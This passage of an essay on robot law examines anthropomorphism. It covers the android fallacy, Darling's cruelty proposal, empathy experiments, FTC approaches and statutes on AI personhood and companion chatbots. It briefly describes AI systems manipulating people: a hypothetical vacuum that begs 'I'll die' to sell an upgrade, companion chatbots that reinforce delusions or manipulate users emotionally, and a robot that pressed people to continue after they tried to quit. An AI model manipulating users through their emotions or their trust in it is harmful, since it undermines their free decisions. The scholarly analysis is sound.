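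A pause might only mean that someone is reluctant to break a gadget, so the researchers gave participants a standard empathy questionnaire. Those who scored high on concern for others hesitated for 6.39 seconds, and those who scored low for 3.55. Among participants who saw a still toy, those with more concern for others hesitated longer only if they had read a story. Darling told Lalji, in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that people with high empathy "responded hugely to the framing". "Hugely" is generous for a moderate correlation (0.37), but the result suggests that at least some of the hesitation was sympathy.

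The result for the nameless object suggests that framing is harder to control than "Who's Johnny?" implies. The object's story left out nearly everything an army would leave out, and people still hesitated at least as long as they did over Frank. Perhaps they were only puzzled by a toy that had been behaving oddly. But if a history is enough to evoke sympathy, soldiers who have spent a year with a robot will know its history, and a serial number won't keep them detached from it.

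The experiment also tested only whether a story can increase people's sympathy for a robot, and found that it can. Richards and Smart's argument depends on a description being able to reduce that sympathy, which the experiment didn't test because no group read that the Hexbug was a mere tool.

### Can anyone switch the response off?

Researchers in Breazeal's group at MIT came closer to testing this with children. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues had 22 children aged three to seven play with Tega, a fluffy robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. An adult introduced Tega to some children as a new friend. With the others, the adult called Tega "it" and said the robot would give them directions.

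The introduction made no difference to what the children said about Tega. All who answered said it could be happy, and about three quarters said it could think. Their behaviour differed a little, but not consistently. The children who were introduced to Tega as a machine looked at it more during a task with pictures (46% of the time, against 34%) and less at one point in a sorting game (20% against 49%). More than half of the parents in the "friend" group remarked that their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual, and none did in the other group. With so few children, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. Tega also asked every child about their favourite colour, which may have undone the effect of the adult's introduction a minute before.

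Expertise doesn't seem to prevent anthropomorphism either. In an interview for Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, Darling says that when she showed a Paro seal to the roboticists she works with, they cooed over it, even though they design robots to give off such cues. She concludes that the tendency is very hard to counteract, and draws a comparison with some animal researchers, who now try to stay aware of their own projections and steer them because they can't get rid of them.

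*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), by Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers at the University of Manitoba, builds a legal argument on the conflict between the two positions. In their account, Richards and Smart want law based on what robots are, and Darling "pushes back" because the public will anthropomorphize robots anyway. The work they cite for this, Darling's chapter in *Robot Law*, is more safely read as a rival proposal than as a reply, because it began as a paper for the same day of the same conference as Richards and Smart's.

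Berzuk and colleagues largely agree with Darling about the psychology. They write about informed consent, which doctors obtain by making sure a patient understands an operation before agreeing to it. They argue that a person can know exactly what a social robot is and still respond to it as a social being, so telling people the facts may not leave them free to decide. Their most striking example is a 2016 experiment by Denise Geiskkovitch and colleagues, in which a robot supervised people doing dull tasks. The participants knew that they could quit at any time. When they tried to, the robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed, though many thought it was broken or mistaken. Some explained that they saw no point in arguing with a machine that couldn't respond to anything new, so they obeyed it without committing the android fallacy.

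The experiment is weaker evidence of a social instinct than it first appears, because people in a laboratory may be obeying the researchers behind the robot. Even if Berzuk and colleagues are right, their point applies much more to users than to lawmakers. The man in the room with the robot dog has to respond to its whimper at once, while a legislator can spend a year reading reports and hearing from engineers. Richards and Smart's advice may therefore be useful to legislatures but nearly useless as a warning label for users.

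Smart's later work on fault is compatible with this, because it requires sellers to redesign a product when no warning would work. If buyers cannot help trusting a robot dog too much, the company has to make a dog that deserves that trust or invites less of it. Berzuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing sellers of social robots with bars. A bar profits from drink that weakens its customers' judgement, so the law requires it to take steps to keep them safe. A company that uses a robot's charm to make people less cautious might have a similar duty.

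Berzuk and colleagues also show why Richards and Smart still have a point. They explain the android fallacy and apply it to other scholars, but they leave open whether the duties should fall on the designers or on "the robot programming itself". If the duties fell on the program, which can't pay for a broken wrist, the designers would escape them in just the way that Richards and Smart feared.

### From toasters to animals

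In her 2021 book *The New Breed*, Darling moves closer to Smart's view of responsibility. She argues that people should compare robots with animals instead of humans, because animals have worked alongside us for thousands of years thanks to skills that differ from ours. She told Selinger that it is "a total fallacy" to argue, as many do, that every robot should be humanoid because the world is built for human bodies.

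Comparing robots to animals also gives Darling an account of who is responsible for harm, which her 2012 proposal lacked. She thinks blaming a runaway robot is as absurd as blaming a tiger that a zookeeper carelessly let out. Ancient laws on clay tablets set out what should happen when someone's ox wandered into the street and hurt a person. This precedent is useful against companies that excuse harm by saying their robots are unpredictable, because an ox is about as unpredictable as a robot and lawmakers never concluded that nobody was responsible for it.

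But taken literally, the animal metaphor could relieve designers of responsibility, which is the same harm that Richards and Smart expected from the human metaphor. Darling's examples don't bring out this risk. When an animal hurts someone, the law looks to the person who kept it, because an animal has no manufacturer. Suppose that, the night before the accident, the company had sent the robot dog a software update that made it run faster indoors. A court that thought of the robot as a dog would start with the owner, who knew nothing about the update, rather than with the company, as it would if it thought of the robot as a toaster.

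Animals also have feelings, so comparing robots to them may encourage the belief that robots feel, which the metaphor is meant to replace. Darling answers that people have never consistently protected animals because of their feelings. She warned in a Freethink interview that, without some thought, people may end up caring more about a robot that feels nothing than about a slug in the garden. When Selinger asked whether laws would protect the robots people find cute and ignore the annoying ones, she agreed that this was the most plausible future, but added, "I'm not saying it's the best path."

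That remark narrows the disagreement considerably. Darling's view, read as a forecast, is compatible with everything Richards and Smart wrote in 2012, since they also expected people's feelings about robots to shape the law, though they wanted to prevent it. By 2021 Darling hoped that talking about robots would make people think harder about how they treat animals.

### Who made the robot lifelike?

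Smart and Darling both use "anthropomorphism" for a response in the person looking at the robot. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) keeps that meaning and uses "anthropomimesis" for what the designer does, which is to build humanlike features into a robot, such as a nose, eyelashes or a habit of making conversation. People can become attached to a vacuum cleaner that has none of these features and feel nothing for a robot that has many.

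Axelsson and Shevlin draw the distinction partly to settle who is responsible for a user's reaction. The user may be responsible for an unusual reaction to a plain machine, but the designer is responsible if the reaction follows directly from "aggressively anthropomimetic design choices". They make an exception for children and people with cognitive impairments, whose reactions a developer should plan for even if the robot barely imitates humans. They discuss only likeness to humans, but say a similar distinction might hold for robots that imitate animals.

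The company chose to make the robot dog whimper, but the mother supplied the idea that it had turned vicious. Richards and Smart warn about beliefs like hers, which people bring to the machine themselves. Darling's argument from sentiment also begins with what people bring, but her tentative definition of a social robot depends on what the designer did. Her law would therefore protect robots that companies had made appealing and exclude some, like the mine-clearing robot, that people had come to care about without being prompted by the design.

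Given this distinction, both sides could also support a rule that regulates a robot's simulated pain instead of how people treat the robot. A legislature worried about the child could require companies to let parents turn off simulated pain, or to leave it out of toys. Such a rule would concern a robot's form, but only because of a specific effect on people, and it would put the duty on the company, where Smart thinks duties belong.

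It would not help with robots that are valuable only because they imitate living things. A Paro that did not act like a living seal would be useless to the patients who stroke it. Suppose a visitor to a nursing home cuts one open in front of patients who treat it as alive. Property law would make him pay the home for its robot, but the patients didn't own it. Darling's proposal would make the act an offence. Richards and Smart could answer that a law against deliberately distressing vulnerable people would also cover the visitor's act, without needing to mention robots.

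## How have other robot-law scholars dealt with anthropomorphism?

Richards and Smart would handle most cases with laws that never mention robots. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that the old categories will still work. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he argues that robots differ from earlier technology in ways that matter to lawyers. A robot can injure people, which a website can't, and may do things that nobody anticipated. People also experience it as a social actor, a quality Calo calls "social valence".

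Calo thinks the law generally divides the world into people and tools. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits someone, a court presumes the warehouse was careless, but if a man jumps out, the court asks whether he was doing his job. Robots fit neither category neatly. Calo cites experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, whose subjects did not think humanlike robots were alive but still attributed mental states to them and found it hard to cause them discomfort.

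### The vandal and the bystander

Calo asks what should happen if a man vandalizing a humanlike robot accidentally hits a passer-by. If he had thrown a brick at a wall, meaning only to damage property, the law would treat the injury as an accident, though perhaps a reckless one. If he had aimed at one person and hit another, the law would transfer his intent to the person he hit and hold him responsible for a deliberate injury. Calo thinks that transferring intent in the robot case "arguably furthers the purposes of criminal and tort law".

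Presumably the idea is that someone who can attack a thing with a face is more dangerous than someone who attacks a wall. But courts transfer intent because the attacker meant to hurt a person and hit the wrong one. The vandal knows that the robot is a machine and never meant to hurt anybody. Richards and Smart could fairly call this reasoning the android fallacy, applied to the robot's attacker. If the vandal had mistaken a very realistic robot for a person, he would have meant to hurt a person, and a court could probably hold him responsible without any new rule about robots.

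Another of Calo's examples is harder to dismiss. In American law, someone injured while rescuing a person, but not a possession, can recover damages from whoever caused the danger. Pets count as possessions, and a New York court rejected a claim by someone who had gone onto a roof to rescue a cat. Calo asks whether courts can apply the same rule to people who form "deep and predictable attachments to machines", such as the soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. A company that designs a robot to be loved can foresee that an owner may run into a burning house to save it. A court could accept this without thinking the robot is anything like a person. But people's attachment to cats is just as predictable, and the New York court still rejected the claim.

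Calo also reports some evidence for what Richards and Smart feared. In a Stanford study, the more humanlike a robot was, the more its operators shared the blame with it when a task failed. They also shared the credit for success. The study looked at operators rather than manufacturers and did not involve lawsuits, but it suggests that a robot's appearance can affect whom people hold responsible. Calo expects companies to notice this, and he imagines the maker of a surgical robot negotiating with a hospital over how staff describe it to patients, with "no names, no gender", hoping to influence whom a patient sues.

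He concludes that the law may need a new category of legal subject, "halfway between person and object", and gives Darling's proposal as one reason.

### Balkin's reply

Jack Balkin, who teaches constitutional law at Yale, answered Calo in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He doubts that a technology has "essential qualities" for the law to respond to, because people keep finding new uses for it. He points out that thirty years earlier, people might have said the essential quality of a mobile phone was making calls away from home.

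He applies this to social valence, arguing that people respond to a machine's interactivity rather than its body, since toasters have bodies too. Software that talks may affect people at least as strongly as a robot that moves, because people have long associated speech with being human. This is a problem for both 2012 papers, which covered only physical machines.

Balkin replaces social valence with the "substitution effect". He says people let a robot stand in for a person or an animal for some purposes and stop when it suits them, usually without mistaking it for a living thing. A family might treat its robot dog as a pet while the children are small and as an old appliance when the family moves house.

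Balkin expects people to be equally opportunistic in court. A company will claim its robot's invention as its own, but if the same robot breaks someone's arm, the company will stress that nobody could have predicted it. Balkin agrees with Calo that the law is a long way from treating robots as responsible for anything. He therefore wants lawyers to ask how to divide rights and duties among the people around the robot.

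Richards and Smart could agree with Balkin up to this point, but they disagree with him about legal fictions, which are things that courts knowingly pretend in order to make a rule work. Balkin suggests that a court might pretend that a robot had a guilty mind in order to apply *respondeat superior*, the rule that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot brings a patient the wrong drug, and the patient can't show that any human being was careless. If the court treats the robot as a careless employee, the hospital pays. Richards and Smart feared that thinking of robots as people would let humans avoid liability, but in this case it makes the hospital liable.

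The fiction that a robot is an employee has its own risk, because employers are generally not liable for what employees do outside their jobs. A hospital could argue that its robot had acted on its own, outside its job, much as the owner of the robot dog told his insurer that it "got excited". Strict liability would make the hospital pay without pretending that the robot is an employee. Balkin mentions that option but worries that it could stifle innovation and may not suit criminal law.

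He would also allow a fiction of the kind Darling proposed. He writes that the law might protect robots from some forms of abuse because people who abuse robots might also abuse people, children or animals. This reason covers Darling's argument about cruelty, which depends on missing evidence, but not her argument from public sentiment.

### Which mistake do judges make?

At We Robot in April 2016, Calo presented nine case studies of robots in American court decisions. Dent-Spargo (2016) reports in *Robots in US Law* that Calo found judges disagreed about much else but shared the idea that a robot is a programmable machine that by definition can't be spontaneous. Calo considers this idea out of date.

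It is also close to the view that Richards and Smart recommended. They expected legal decision-makers to see robots as too much like people, but the judges Calo studied underestimated what modern robots can do. This weakens their forecast but doesn't refute it, because in some of the decisions the robot was only a metaphor for a person who acts, or is told to act, in an unusual way. Those decisions give little idea of how a judge would react to a robot that whimpers in the courtroom.

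Smart spoke the following day. He had surveyed participants at We Robot 2013, who identified themselves as roboticists, legal scholars, policy scholars or "other", on the basics of robotics and the law around it. He found, according to We Robot's *William D. Smart on ‘What do We Really Know About Robots’*, that "none of us knows as much as we think we do". These people were interested enough in both fields to attend the conference, so ordinary judges and legislators probably knew less about robots. Smart also found that engineers knew less law than they should. The programme of We Robot (2016) shows one attempt at a remedy. The day before the conference, Smart ran a workshop on the technical side of robotics, Darling ran one on the social side, and Woodrow Hartzog ran one on the law.

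### Restraining the companies

In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015), who later wrote with Smart about fault, argues that the law should respond to people's feelings for robots by restraining companies that exploit those feelings, not by protecting the robots. He would give the lead to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

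His family owned a robot vacuum cleaner and called it Rocco. He imagines a later model, from a less scrupulous company, with a cute face and a voice. It tells the family jokes for years, and they become attached to it. One day it sputters, looks up and says "Daddy", then coughs and warns that without a software upgrade "I'll die".

American law treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, on a point that matters, to the consumer's detriment. Rocco's plea doesn't fit this definition well, because a reasonable adult knows that a vacuum cleaner can't die. The rule against unfair practices fits better. The FTC has said that it may act when a seller "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", and an owner's affection for Rocco could be such an obstacle even if the owner believes nothing false. Hartzog is less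 sure, and calls robots that push people towards a choice the "murkiest" area for the FTC, because all people play roles when they deal with one another and it is hard to say when persuasion becomes exploitation.

Outright deception is easier to police. Hartzog describes robots that seem to act by themselves while a hidden person controls them, as Tega's operator did in the MIT study with children. People may tell such a robot things they would never tell the operator. He also mentions promotional videos that speed up a robot's movements or show abilities it doesn't have yet. The FTC has dealt with similar tricks before, as when it accused Campbell's of putting marbles in the bottom of a bowl so that its soup seemed to contain more vegetables.

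Hartzog mentions Darling's proposal as one possible response to people's emotional investment in robots. His own proposal would stop a company from making Rocco beg, but it would let the owner kick Rocco down the stairs. Anyone who worries that kicking Rocco will make the owner callous, or teach a child to be cruel, would still want something like Darling's law.

Hartzog's choice of agency also leaves a gap in protection for people who don't own the robot. Kaminski (2015), in *Who Regulates the Robots?*, praises his guide to the FTC's powers but thinks naming one regulator as the best may be counterproductive. She cites Meg Jones's point that the FTC is not well equipped to handle problems with other people's devices. A guest whom Rocco films in the hallway, for example, hasn't bought or agreed to anything. Hartzog does want the FTC to work with other agencies, so he and Kaminski differ mainly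 over who should lead.

Smart later co-wrote *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017) with Kaminski, Rueben and others. It proposes "honest anthropomorphism" as one of five principles for protecting privacy around home robots. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), a paper about chatbots that pass for human, repeats the 2017 paper's example of a robot that appears to cover its eyes but keeps watching through a camera in its neck.

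This principle is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the android fallacy. The robot with the hidden camera collects the same images whether or not it covers its eyes, so a rule based only on function would treat both versions alike. The gesture matters because it leads people to think they are unobserved. By 2017, Smart had accepted that a humanlike feature may need its own design rule when it misleads people, but he still put the duty on the robot's builders.

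Regulators have since applied similar reasoning to software. *The Luring Test*, an FTC post about generative AI, warns companies against using "unearned human trust" to steer people into harmful decisions about money, health or jobs. The evidence of harm has also shifted toward software. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) lists the documented harms behind current efforts to govern humanlike AI, including chatbots that reinforce delusions, emotional manipulation by AI companions, and users who lose the motivation to seek human company. These cases seem to support Balkin's doubt about drawing a sharp line between robots and other AI.

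### Could a robot be a legal person?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots", possibly "electronic personality", as one way to handle damage caused by robots. Ryan Abbott says, in a passage on the michaelgheller Substack, that more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea.

Pointing out the android fallacy answers only some of such proposals. In *I, Robot?*, a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, Chesterman (2024) separates two reasons for making something a legal person. One is inherent, and is the reason the law recognizes human beings. The other is instrumental. The law makes companies into persons because it is economically useful, and nobody has to believe that a company resembles a human being. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits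 of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) observed that advocates of personality for AI typically argue in instrumental terms.

Pointing out that robots aren't people therefore doesn't defeat the comparison with companies. A better objection is that if victims had to sue the robot itself, its maker would have a reason to give it as little money or insurance as possible, even if everyone involved knew exactly what a robot was.

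Chesterman thinks that neither reason is enough to justify legal personality for robots today. He adds that a further reason may become more pressing in the medium term, if people create AI systems that far surpass humans. The question may then be whether those systems recognize us. His view leaves more room for change than Smart's remark in Miami that robots will always be toasters.

Goding and Tranter, two legal scholars in Australia, argue in *The Robot and Human Futures* (2023) that the problem goes deeper than the android fallacy. In their view, robot law rests on a "human paradigm" taken from science fiction, above all from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers exterminate humanity, and from Isaac Asimov's stories about robots built to obey. Both writers worry about the human future, give each robot its own body, and keep robots and humans apart. Goding and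 Tranter say that legal scholars do the same, even those who know that robots aren't people. Real automation, however, is often spread across devices and networks and closely mixed up with the people who use it.

This criticism applies to both 2012 papers, which also start from a single physical machine. A court that examined only the robot dog, for example, would miss the company's overnight software update. But a court can deal with that without giving up the distinction between humans and machines, by finding out who controlled which part of the system. Balkin had already suggested this when he wrote about self-driving cars that receive updates without their owners' knowledge. Goding and Tranter's point is a bigger problem for Darling's proposal, because a law against cruelty to robots needs to identify the thing that someone was cruel to.

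### What legislators have done

American states have begun to rule out personhood for AI. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to recognize AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water as legal persons. The list suggests that legislators were thinking about campaigns for the rights of nature at least as much as about robots. In 2025, Ohio legislators introduced House Bill 469, which deals only with AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies.

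These measures are closest to the position of Richards and Smart, since they reject the metaphor of the machine as a person. They go further than Chesterman, who finds legal personality unjustified today but does not rule it out permanently. Denying a machine personhood doesn't settle who pays for the damage it does. The Ohio bill separately holds the people and companies behind an AI system responsible for the harm.

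California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, is closer to Hartzog's approach. It regulates companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their humanlike features and their ability to keep up a relationship with a user. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. They must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue.

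The statute singles out machines that seem human, but like a rule on simulated pain, it does so because of their effect on users, and it puts every duty on a company. Its weakness is that it relies heavily on telling people the facts, and Berzuk and colleagues doubt that this is enough to leave users free to decide.
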